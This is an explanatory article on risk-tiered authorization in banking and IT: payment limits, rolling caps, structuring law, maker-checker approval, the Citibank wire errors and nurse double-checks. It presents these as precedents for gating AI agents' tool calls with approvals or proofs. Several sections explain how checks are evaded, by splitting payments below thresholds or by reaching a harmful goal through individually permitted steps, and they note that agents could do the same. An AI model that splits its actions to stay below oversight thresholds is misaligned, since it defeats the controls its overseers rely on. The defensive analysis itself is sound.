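# Risk-tiered authorization in banking and IT operations as a precedent for gating AI actions

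## What risk-tiered authorization is and why it is cited for AI agents

Risk-tiered authorization means sorting operations by the harm they could do, letting routine ones through with little or no checking, and holding dangerous ones for closer review. Banks use it for payments, and IT departments use it for changes to running systems. Researchers now propose it for AI agents, which are language models that call software tools and can therefore move money, delete files or install code without a person carrying out each step.

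### One payment through a bank

Suppose a company in the United States wants to pay $2 million to a supplier it has never paid before. An employee enters the instruction in the bank's online portal, and the bank prepares to send the money over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large and urgent payments. *Wire Transfers* (2024), an examination guide from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, describes Fedwire settlement as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". The bank cannot simply reverse the transfer if the instruction turns out to be false, so it has to do any checks before it sends the money.

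The bank's software first assigns the payment to a tier, a class of operations that all get the same level of checking. The amount is the obvious criterion, but FDIC examiners also look for rules on the time of day, the beneficiary's country and whether the beneficiary is new. A $300 payment to a regular supplier would normally go in a tier with no human check. Banks process a large share of their payments "straight through", with little or no manual work, according to *Payment Systems* (2021), a handbook from the OCC, which supervises US national banks.

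A two-million-dollar payment to an unfamiliar recipient falls into a higher risk tier. A second person, who did not enter the instruction, must approve it, and each approver has a dollar limit. Under separate FDIC procedures, examiners also confirm that the bank refers payments beyond an agreed overdraft limit to someone with the authority to approve them. After approval, the bank sends a message to the Federal Reserve, which moves the money between the two banks' accounts and forwards the instruction to the recipient's bank. Finally, the bank records the payment. Examiners of US credit unions, following the NCUA's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures*, ask for audit logs and twelve months of reports on the credentials that give access to the wire system.

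The steps are to classify the operation, assign it to a tier, check it, execute it and record it. A change to a live database goes through much the same steps, with a risk rating instead of a dollar amount.

Authentication establishes who or what sent an instruction, while authorization is the decision that this particular instruction may go ahead. (The OCC handbook uses "authorization" more narrowly, for the payer's own instructions about amount, payee and timing.) An employee's password and security token establish who is logged in, but not whether that employee may send $2 million to a particular supplier. A thief with a stolen token passes authentication, as does an honest employee who has believed a forged invoice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for software, noting that an agent may hold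 a valid credential and still lack the authority for a specific request.

The other distinction is between preventive controls, which act before an operation takes effect, and detective controls, which find it afterwards. Dollar limits and second approvals are preventive, while reconciliation, in which the bank compares its records with an independent source, is detective. Detection may be enough for an operation that someone can undo, but it usually comes too late for a Fedwire transfer because the money has already gone. Reversibility is partly a design choice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with each other across organisations, includes a cooling-off period before transactions clear, so that people have time to step in. It classes this as a recovery measure, and human review of purchases above a set value as prevention.

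### Where the threshold should lie

Checks cost money and time, so a bank needs some rule for which payments deserve one. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the check catches it, and c the cost of the check. Without the check, the bank expects to lose p × L. With it, the bank pays c every time and still loses p × L × (1 − d) on the wrong payments that slip past. The check therefore pays when

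p × L × d > c.

If a €50,000 payment has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the expected loss without a check is €5. A check that costs €5 and catches 60% of wrong payments would save €3 on average, so the bank is better off letting the payment through. The chance that a payment is wrong and the check catches it is 0.00006, so the break-even amount is €5 divided by 0.00006, or about €83,000.

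The break-even amount depends heavily on the inputs. If tired reviewers catch 20% of wrong payments instead of 60%, it rises to €250,000. If payments to new beneficiaries are wrong one time in 1,000, the break-even for those payments falls to about €8,300, which is a good reason not to sort by amount alone. The example also sets L equal to the whole payment, which is right for a transfer to a thief but too high for a typing error where an honest recipient returns the money.

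*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads financial documents. Human review is worthwhile when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the software's reading is correct and r is the chance that an error remains after review. Substituting q = 1 − p and r = p(1 − d) gives the rule above. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields whose errors have different consequences.

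The rule only decides whether to check an action, but refusing is a third option. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that holds a customer's address, stored sixty days ago. It can ship printed documents there without asking. Before it ships something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it should decline. They prove that when a check is imperfect, above some level of consequence even a reassuring result leaves too much risk, so the agent should decline without checking. In the bank example, a payment that has passed the check is still wrong about one time in 25,000. On €50 million, that is an expected loss of €2,000. If refusing the payment would cost less than that, the bank should refuse it without running the €5 check.

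Wang and colleagues also tested a gate built on this reasoning in a simulated environment of software tools. It spent 33.9% less on verification than a fixed policy with the same information, and by their measure neither let a harmful action through. That percentage can't be applied to banking, because unchecked actions were harmful in about two-thirds of the test cases, whereas nearly every payment a bank handles is genuine.

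A more serious difficulty is that p may change when the bank moves its threshold. The rule treats p as fixed, like the rate of typing errors, but thieves adapt to the threshold, and the OCC notes that attackers often single out large-value payments. Suppose a thief learns, from an insider or by trial, that checks begin at €83,000, and so asks for €80,000. If enough others do the same that one payment in 1,000 just below the threshold is fraudulent, then each unchecked payment of €80,000 carries an avoidable expected loss of €48, which the bank accepts to save €5. Fraud above the threshold falls at the same time, so in the bank's own figures the checks will appear to catch very little, and it will look safe to raise the threshold.

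### The proposal for AI agents

For an AI agent, the natural counterpart of a payment instruction is the tool call, a request for outside software to do something. Surapani and colleagues argue for authorizing each call individually instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start of a job.

Several designs published in 2026 borrow openly from banking. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit approval before an agent's bank transfer takes effect, because nobody can silently reverse an executed payment. It describes this as a software version of banks' maker-checker control, in which one person enters a transaction and another approves it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) caps the value of any refund or credit change that a customer-service agent may make alone and sends larger ones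 to a person. It uses a value cap rather than a threshold on the agent's confidence because an agent can be highly confident and wrong.

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) makes the general case for the precedent in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*. Institutions have long governed physicians, judges and financial officers by demanding independent evidence when they act, rather than by monitoring their deliberations. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, an agent plans freely but cannot itself execute designated high-risk actions. To release new software, for instance, it must collect signed statements from the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each statement is valid only for that request and expires. Because collecting the statements is slow, Salfeld-Nebgen considers the scheme a poor fit for routine, high-volume operations, so it needs tiers.

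A more ambitious version replaces the approver with a mathematical proof. Its best-known statement is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system or its output meets the specification relative to the world model, and no output is released unless it passes this check. For an agent that pays invoices, the world model would cover accounts, fees and pending transfers, and the specification might be that total spending never exceeds a budget.

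A proof "relative to the world model" is only as reliable as that model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, that guarantees only about 37%. They also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises against it. For instance, a payment threshold can stop catching theft once thieves learn to stay below it.

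Proofs are also expensive. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described the burden as very high even for fairly simple properties of software, because the work required rare specialists. AI has since made proofs much cheaper. In *MAGS*, Wu, Roberts and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write machine-checked safety proofs for 220 programs, and all 220 attempts succeeded. Depending on the type of program, the average was 36 to 68 minutes and $8.60 to $10.17 per program. That is a small cost for a program that controls a robot arm but too much for one that renames a file, and Wu and colleagues recommend the method for high-consequence work. Simpler guarantees can be much faster to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports monitors that check an agent's behaviour against a formal rule in milliseconds.

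The selective version of the proposal therefore leaves the agent unverified, lets its routine actions run freely, and requires a proof only for actions that could do great harm. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a similar gate, which lets an agent's reversible actions run and holds irreversible ones for human review unless prior verification of the agent's instructions covers those actions.

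Other designs deal with the cost without using tiers. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require a proof for every tool call. In their example, a travel agent's software has a budget of €2,000 and must prove before each booking that the total, including fees, will stay within it. They leave finding the proof to the agent, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. Since every call is checked, the agent cannot avoid checks by keeping its actions below a threshold. However, a call does not run if the agent finds no proof for it, and the researchers have not yet measured how often that would stop useful work. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes verifying the software layer between the AI and the outside world once, for every action the AI could emit. Requiring proofs only in the top tier is therefore a response to their current cost. If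 c falls, the break-even amount in the rule above falls in proportion.

Political support for the strictest version has weakened. In 2024, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set out to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application.

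### Four questions for any control

Whether a person or a proof does the checking, how much a control is worth depends on four things.

1. Does the tier cover the harmful operation? Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that somebody must first decide which actions count as high-risk, and that an agent could still reach a harmful goal through steps that are each permitted. Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of many small actions among the main unsolved problems.

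2. Does the checker see the truth? An approver who looks at a forged invoice approves a forged invoice. Proofs have their own form of the problem: 18 of the 100 command-line programs that Wu and colleagues verified went on to fail an independent security test, mostly because the formal rules left out some effects of privileged access and of programs running at the same time.

3. Is the checker independent? Two signatures add little if both people rely on the same screen, or if one of them can create the other's account. FDIC examiners accordingly look for separation between those who enter payments, those who approve them and those who grant access.

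4. What happens to exceptions? Systems fail, approvers go on holiday and some payments cannot wait, so every bank has a way around its normal procedure. The FDIC guide has examiners review the written policy on exceptions, and assess the controls on backup systems as well as on the primary ones.

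## Payment limits and the splitting of transactions

A payment limit is one of the cheapest controls a bank can run, because software can apply it to every instruction without knowing what the payment is for. Its protection against a thief who stays just under it depends on what the bank counts toward the limit.

A per-transaction limit blocks any payment above a set amount or sends it to an approver. A daily limit caps the total that leaves an account in a day. Limits by role depend on who gives the instruction, so a clerk might release up to €10,000 and a finance director up to €500,000. Limits by beneficiary depend on who receives the money, so a supplier of ten years' standing gets a higher limit than one added this morning. Similarly, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets consumers keep a list of trusted payees, and their bank may skip the extra identity check on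 payments to those payees. The bank must run that check whenever the consumer changes the list, so a thief would have to pass it to add an account.

A daily limit is a cumulative limit, which caps the total value or number of operations in a period. Banks also call a cumulative limit over a short period a velocity limit. If the total resets at midnight, a thief can send the full allowance at 23:55 and again at 00:05. A rolling window prevents this by applying the limit to the 24 hours up to each payment.

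### The rolling-window check

For each new instruction, the software does the following.

1. It adds up everything the account has sent in the last 24 hours, including payments it has accepted but not yet executed.
2. It adds the new amount.
3. It compares the sum with the cap.
4. If the sum is within the cap, it releases the payment and records it. Otherwise it holds the payment for an approver.

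The software has to count each payment toward the limit as soon as it is accepted. If it counted only executed payments, twenty instructions arriving in the same second would each be checked against a total of zero, and all twenty would pass.

Suppose a company requires a second approval for payments of €10,000 or more and has no other limit. An intruder with a clerk's login sends twenty payments of €9,900, and €198,000 leaves the account without review. A rolling cap of €25,000 on total payments would block the third one.

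| Payment | Sent in the last 24 hours | Total with this payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | €9,900 | Release |
| 2 | €9,900 | €19,800 | Release |
| 3 | €19,800 | €29,700 | Hold |

The intruder gets €19,800, or €25,000 with enough knowledge of the cap to trim the third payment to €5,200.

The cap counts only what leaves one account in one day, though, so an intruder can get around it by spreading payments over several days or accounts. At €25,000 a day, moving €198,000 takes eight days from one account, or one day from eight accounts that each have their own cap. A bank concerned mainly about new payees might instead cap payments per beneficiary, but then ten accomplices can each receive €19,800 on the same day. In general, a daily cap of C applied separately to k accounts or beneficiaries allows up to C × k × n over n days.

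The remedy is to check each payment against several cumulative limits at once. The company could add a cap on its total outflow across all accounts and payees, and another over a longer period, such as €60,000 in thirty days for payments that nobody has approved. A patient intruder could then take at most €60,000 in that period. The €2,000 travel budget in Ciliberto and colleagues' example is also a cumulative limit, one that covers the whole trip.

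A counter alone cannot show which accounts belong together. Money can move through accounts in different names or at different banks, and then no single bank sees the total. American law on cash deposits has had to deal with this problem for decades.

### The American cash report and the crime of structuring

Banks in the United States must file a report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Filing the report gives investigators a record without delaying the deposit, so it is a detective control, but splitting transactions defeats it in the same way it defeats a payment limit.

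Federal rules therefore require a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day (*Aggregation*, in the eCFR, the rules' online edition). The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, and includes transactions at all its domestic branches. According to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the FFIEC's manual for bank examiners, deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day. If a customer leaves $6,000 in the night safe on Saturday and hands over another $6,000 on Monday, the two therefore count as a $12,000 deposit.

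Software can add up deposits, but somebody has to decide which ones to add, and the difficult part is deciding who "the same person" is. *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012), from the trade site BankersOnline, answers a banker's question about a wife who deposits $4,000 in a joint account on the day her husband deposits $7,000 in a business account. According to the answer, the bank need not combine the deposits or report the $11,000, assuming the business is a separate legal entity, because neither the depositor nor the beneficiary is the same. When several companies have one owner, whether to combine their deposits depends on all the facts and circumstances, under a ruling by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

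The counter also resets each business day and excludes transactions at other banks. Congress addressed this in 1986 by making evasion a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 USC 5324) forbids structuring a transaction, or trying to, to avoid the report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The regulatory definition, *Structure (structuring)*, covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. Someone who deposits $9,000 at one bank on Monday and $9,000 at another on Tuesday triggers no report, but has committed a crime if the purpose was to avoid one.

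A shop that takes $9,000 a day and banks it every evening does much the same thing lawfully. Banks can't tell the two cases apart from the amounts alone, so they tend to report both. According to the Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, a transaction below the $10,000 threshold is among the most common reasons for filing a suspicious activity report, a separate and more detailed form. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants to cut back the whole system, and its figures don't show how many of those reports concerned real evasion. But they do suggest that the ban on splitting has led banks to scrutinize transactions below the official threshold too, with no clear lower limit.

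The American design uses a simple counter to catch obvious payment splitting and relies on the threat of prison to deter the rest. That threat assumes a person acting with a purpose, so the counter would have to catch an AI agent that happened to split its payments.

### The European counters for small payments

EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, meaning the payer must prove their identity with at least two independent factors, such as a card and a PIN. The Commission's regulation exempts small payments but uses counters to keep them from adding up to a large sum without authentication.

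| | Contactless in a shop (Article 11) | Online and other remote payments (Article 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | €50 | €30 |
| Total since the last strong authentication | €150 | €100 |
| Or number of payments since then | 5 | 5 |

These counters run from the last strong authentication rather than over a fixed number of hours. This protects better against a patient thief than a rolling window would, because only someone who knows the PIN can renew the allowance on a stolen card.

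The "or" in the table means that a provider may choose to count either the total value of payments or the number of them. EBA's *Contactless payments at point of sale*, an answer from the EU's banking regulator to a bank's question, confirms this. A provider can let through five payments of €50, or €250 in all, if it counts the number, and thirty payments of €5 if it counts the value.

In *Application of the low-value contactless exemption*, the EBA also decided that a plastic card and the version of that card on a phone have separate counters, even when both draw on one account. The submission that prompted the ruling gave a good reason for this. If the counter were shared, an owner who had not yet noticed the loss of a card would keep resetting the thief's allowance by authenticating on the phone. Separate counters firmly limit the loss from each stolen card, but they raise the most that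 an account can lose if several devices go missing, a weakness similar to that of the eight accounts with eight caps in the example above.

The European amounts may soon change. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) reports that EU legislators published the agreed text of new payment rules in April 2026. A&L Goodbody, another law firm, expects new technical standards to replace the 2018 regulation and adjust the exemptions, perhaps with different thresholds for consumers and businesses (*PSD3 and PSR*).

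Until 19 March 2026, British rules allowed contactless payments of up to £100 each and required a PIN after a total of £300 or five payments. Since then, a provider may skip authentication for any contactless payment it identifies as low-risk, and may set its own limits. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, announced the change in 2025. Its *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) reports that 84% of the public respondents to its consultation opposed the change. Many feared more fraud, and many wanted to set their own limits. Most big high-street banks already offer personal limits, but the industry told the regulator that fewer than 1% of customers who could change theirs do so.

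Little has changed in practice so far. The regulator expected most providers to keep their limits in the short term. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, notes that card terminals and industry rules would also have to change before shops could take contactless card payments above £100.

Contactless fraud in Britain came to £41.5 million in 2023, about 6% of all unauthorised payment fraud, according to the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025). UK Finance puts contactless card spending in 2025 at £311 billion. The figures are from different years, but together they roughly suggest a loss of between one and two pence per £100 spent. Such a low rate is a reasonable argument for leaving limits to providers, who must refund most victims anyway. It is weaker evidence of what would happen without limits, because limits were in force during the period measured.

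### Evidence that people aim below thresholds

The best evidence that people respond to thresholds comes from government purchasing. Many countries require an open competition, or at least more paperwork, for contracts above a set value, and they record each contract's value. Economists plot the number of contracts at each value. The curve should pass smoothly through the threshold unless officials are avoiding it, in which case there are unusually many contracts just below it and unusually few just above, a pattern known as bunching.

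Researchers have found contract values bunched just below procurement thresholds in several countries. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts below newly created thresholds. Contract values bunched just under these thresholds, more so in construction and services than in goods. Because the thresholds were new, an old habit of pricing at round numbers is unlikely to explain the bunching. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found a break in the distribution of anticipated contract values at the threshold below which Hungary had stopped requiring an open auction. In the United States, Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, used a change in the threshold for federal contracts and also found substantial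 bunching.

Not all public authorities manipulate contract values to stay below a threshold. *Bunching Below Thresholds to Manipulate Public Procurement* (Tas, 2023) used data on more than two million contracts across the EU and found a high probability of manipulation at 10–13% of the authorities it tested. Those authorities were less likely to hold competitive tenders and repeatedly awarded contracts to the same firms. *Buyer Heterogeneity in Public Procurement* (Paltseva and Spagnolo) reports that in Sweden, only certain types of authority have contracts that bunch below the EU threshold. An average over all users of a system can therefore look normal even when a minority routinely avoids the check.

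This bunching is not always a sign of corruption, because an official may simply want to avoid months of procedure. Carril found that the extra rules discouraged some purchases altogether, and that contracts under more scrutiny performed worse. A VoxEU column on Italian public works likewise suggests that getting round very strict rules might improve the quality of procurement but also make abuse easier. This implies that honest bank employees will also split payments if approval is slow enough, and that their splits will hide the dishonest ones.

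The method also has a limitation. A bunching study detects a €105,000 contract trimmed to €99,000, but it will probably miss a €100,000 purchase split into ten orders of €10,000, because those orders are far below the threshold and look like ordinary small ones. The studies are therefore likely to understate splitting, by an unknown amount. They also concern officials who know the rules well and have time to plan, so the percentages should not be applied to payment fraud. Still, a bank could run the same test on its own records at little expense. A cluster of payments between €9,500 and €9,999 would be a good reason to check who sent them.

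### The cost of tight limits

The €25,000 cap in the example stops an intruder on the third payment, but it also stops any honest company that pays three invoices of €9,900 in a day. If a bank has 5,000 business customers and each legitimately exceeds the cap on one day in fifty, there will be about 100 false alarms a day. With one real intrusion a month, the approvers will see about 3,000 genuine payments for each fraudulent one.

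Even so, the cap may be worth having. It holds the third payment, which gives an approver the chance to save €178,200 of the €198,000. If approvers catch 60% of intrusions, the average saving is about €107,000 per intrusion, or €36 for each false alarm. The cap saves money overall as long as a false alarm costs less than that, counting the approver's time and the harm to a customer whose supplier gets paid late. If approvers catch only 20%, the figure falls to €12. A bank can reduce false alarms by basing each customer's cap on that customer's payment history, since a cap that suits a small shop will stop a manufacturer's payroll every month.

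Limits also tighten with inflation unless someone adjusts them. GAO calculated that the $10,000 cash reporting threshold of 1972 would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. The number of reports has risen by about 62% since 2002, and an adjusted threshold would have reduced the number by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of the reports in FinCEN's database between 2014 and 2023, according to a GAO figure quoted in the Cato Institute's *Questions for the Record*.

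The IRS, the US tax authority, says the main subject had cash reports on file in nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, which seems to point the other way. Both numbers can be true, since a small fraction of a very large number of reports may still cover most suspects, especially those who deal in cash. But a report on file did not necessarily help the investigation, and only 11.7% of the investigations started from a bank filing of any kind. GAO believes that fewer reports would reduce the burden on banks without making the system less useful to investigators.

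One US bill would raise the cash reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (Congress.wiki). In 2025, however, the government cut the threshold along the Mexican border to $200 for certain money services businesses, such as currency exchangers, then raised it to $1,000 after protests and a lawsuit (Cato Institute, 2026). The $1,000 threshold still applied to some businesses in Texas and New Mexico in September 2026, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026).

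The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds that take into account how long a bank has known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). This would spare many honest businesses a lot of paperwork, but it would also make an old, respectable account more valuable to a money launderer who could gain access to one.

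## Maker-checker approval by a second person

Under maker-checker control, also called dual control or the four-eyes principle, a payment above a set limit usually needs a second person's approval. The control is meant to catch honest mistakes and to make fraud harder by forcing a dishonest employee to recruit or deceive a colleague. Each purpose needs separate evidence, because a checker who is good at spotting typing errors may still collude in fraud.

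### From entry to release

Suppose a clerk has to pay a supplier's invoice for €50,000.

1. The clerk, as maker, enters the payee, account number, amount, currency and date, and submits the payment.
2. The system locks the entry. If the clerk needs to correct something, the system cancels any approval already given and the review starts again.
3. A checker, whose role allows approving payments but not entering them, compares the entry field by field with the source document, which here is the invoice.
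4. The checker approves the payment or sends it back with a reason.
5. If the amount is above a higher threshold, a third person must also approve it.
6. The system releases the payment and records who did what, and when.

Without the lock, a dishonest clerk could get approval for a payment to the supplier and then change the account number. In a stricter version, the checker types the account number and amount from the invoice without seeing the maker's figures, and the system releases the payment only if the two entries match. Two people rarely mistype the same digit, so this catches most typing errors, but it doesn't catch a forged invoice.

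Maker-checker approval is based on segregation of duties, the principle that no one person should control enough steps to carry out an improper operation and hide it. A written rule is not enough to enforce this, because staff fill in for absent colleagues. A checker who stands in for a clerk on holiday may hold both roles for a week, and could then enter a payment and approve it. The software therefore has to compare identities as well as roles, and refuse an approval from anyone who entered or edited that payment. A careful bank also requires a second person to approve new user accounts, so that an administrator cannot create a fictitious user to act as the checker.

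### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose makers get 1% of payments wrong and checkers miss 10% of those errors. If checkers are equally likely to miss any error, 1% × 10% = 0.1% of payments go out wrong, a tenth as many as without a checker.

However, both people can make the same mistake. The invoice may be ambiguous, the screen may be confusing, or both people may have learned the same wrong procedure. Suppose half of the errors are of this kind and the checker misses all of them. Then 0.5% of payments pass with a shared error, and another 0.5% × 10% = 0.05% pass with an ordinary error that the checker overlooked. The total is 0.55%, more than five times the earlier figure.

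In general, if makers err at rate e, a share s of errors misleads everyone, and each of k checkers misses a share m of the rest, the proportion of payments that go out wrong is

e × (s + (1 − s) × mᵏ).

| Arrangement | Wrong payments released per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Maker alone | 1,000 |
| One checker, no shared errors | 100 |
| One checker, half of errors shared | 550 |
| Two checkers, half of errors shared | 505 |

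The extra approver in the last row stops only 45 more errors, compared with 450 for the first checker. If each review costs €5, the first checker is worth having when the average error would cost more than about €1,100, and the extra approver only when it would cost more than about €11,000. This is a reason to reserve the extra approver for large payments. Because no number of approvers can bring the total below 500, a bank with many shared errors would gain more from redesigning a confusing screen than from adding approvers.

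### Citibank and Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank had three people approve a payment, and all of them made the same mistake. The cosmetics company Revlon was restructuring $1.8 billion of loans, most of which were not due for another three years. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, Citibank had to process $7.8 million in interest payments to the lenders.

Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the resulting lawsuit, wrote in his February 2021 judgment that the loan software, Flexcube, offered no easy way to pay the interest alone. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to a "wash account", which would keep the money inside the bank. The manual required them to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". The maker, who worked for the outsourcing company Wipro,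 filled in only "principal".

The checker, also at Wipro, and the final approver, a senior manager at Citibank, both believed that this was sufficient. The checker told the manager by email that the principal was going to the wash account, and the manager replied that it looked good. Flexcube also displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but didn't show the amount. The staff would have expected the same warning even if they had filled in every field correctly, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

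Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million. This was a shared error in the arithmetic above, and a fourth approver with the same training would probably have missed it too. But the total leaving the bank was more than a hundred times what Revlon had asked it to pay. Someone could have caught the mistake by comparing those two figures, without understanding Flexcube.

When Citibank asked for the money back, some lenders returned about $393 million, according to Eurofenix's *A Black Swan Event* (2021). The others kept roughly $500 million, relying on the discharge-for-value defence, which lets a creditor keep money it is owed if it did not know the payment was a mistake. Furman ruled for them. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for the lenders to suspect that such a sophisticated bank had made an error of almost a billion dollars. But *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works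 in Monopoly* (2022), by the law firm Dickinson Law, counts five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars.

An appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022 on two independent grounds. First, the lenders had ample reason to suspect a mistake. Dickinson Law explains that Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because so many people thought the company was insolvent, and a company in that position does not usually repay its loans early and in full. Second, the loans were not yet due, so the lenders had no right to the principal at the time. Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

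The bank therefore got a remedy, but only after more than two years of litigation. The payment also led to large fines, regulatory orders to repair the bank's controls and the removal of its chief executive, according to the Financial Times article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), carried by the Irish Times.

### The $81 trillion credit

The later error in that article's title began in mid-March 2024, when a sanctions filter stopped four payments totalling $280 on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff quickly cleared them, but the payments remained stuck in the system. The bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. Its amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not.

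A second employee, assigned to check the entry, approved it for processing at the start of the next business day. Citigroup then credited the customer's account with $81 trillion. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the entry several hours after that. No money left Citigroup. The bank said the error was between two of its own ledger accounts and that its controls would also have stopped any funds from leaving.

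The third employee found the error by seeing its effect on the balances, whereas the checker had reviewed the entry itself on a screen that few people used. The third employee's check was therefore more independent than a second look at the same screen would have been. But it came after the credit, and it was soon enough only because the bank could still reverse an internal entry. The bank could not reverse the Revlon payment in this way after it was approved and sent.

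The checker approved $81 trillion, a figure far larger than the bank's entire assets. The article doesn't report what the checker saw or thought, but habit is a plausible explanation, since a checker who has approved thousands of correct entries has little reason to expect an absurd one. Software is better suited to catching such amounts. A limit of a few billion dollars that the operator could not override would have stopped the entry before the checker saw it, as would an automatic comparison with the original $280. The error also entered through an exception to the normal process, where such protections are easiest to forget.

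In April 2024, the same month as the $81 trillion credit, an employee in Citigroup's wealth-management business pasted a customer's account number into the dollar-amount field and almost moved about $6 billion. The bank detected the error on the next business day, according to Gillespie (2025) in *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*. Citigroup has since introduced a companywide tool to vet large and unusual payments, according to FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error*.

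According to the Irish Times article, an internal report counted ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024 and thirteen in 2023. Former regulators and risk managers told the newspaper that errors of this size were unusual at American banks. These figures can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because banks do not have to report near misses and nobody publishes how many errors their checkers catch.

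### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have studied much more thoroughly whether a second person finds what the first one missed. Many require two nurses to verify a drug and its dose before giving it to a patient, which is close to what a checker does with a payment. The hospital evidence is the best available test of a second check, although its percentages should not be applied to banking.

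Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses nearly always complied, but they checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse had told the other something that could influence the result, such as the calculated dose. In a bank, the equivalent is a checker who reads the maker's figures and then looks for confirmation in the invoice.

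For doses that the rules required staff to double-check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study is consistent with either a useful benefit or none. The estimate is imprecise partly because only 231 of these doses went without a full double-check.

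Other studies are inconclusive about whether double-checking reduces errors. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed thirteen studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. An older comparison, which *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a reduction of 29%, or less than one error per 1,000 doses. At 6.4 minutes a check, the average that Westbrook and colleagues measured, avoiding each error would take about 124 hours of checking.

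Simulations show more benefit from a second checker, perhaps because researchers can ensure that the check takes place. Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that pairs of nurses identified more errors than nurses working alone. In a larger randomised trial, which Westbrook (2026) describes in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared doses with planted errors. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who had to check separately caught 77.7%.

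Those results allow a rough test of whether the two nurses' checks were independent. If a lone nurse misses 33.7% of errors, two nurses whose misses were unrelated would both miss about 11% (33.7% × 33.7%). The real pairs missed 22%. Adding a second nurse eliminated about a third of a lone nurse's misses, when an independent second check should have eliminated two-thirds. Even with separate checks, something made the nurses miss the same errors or pay less attention.

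Part of the explanation is diffusion of responsibility. When two people share a task, each may put in less effort because the other is there to catch mistakes. Westbrook calls this social loafing, and reports that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to notice a planted error when working in pairs than when checking alone. Less experienced nurses were more prone to it. An independent second check brought no improvement for nurses with under five years' experience, while experienced nurses caught 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs.

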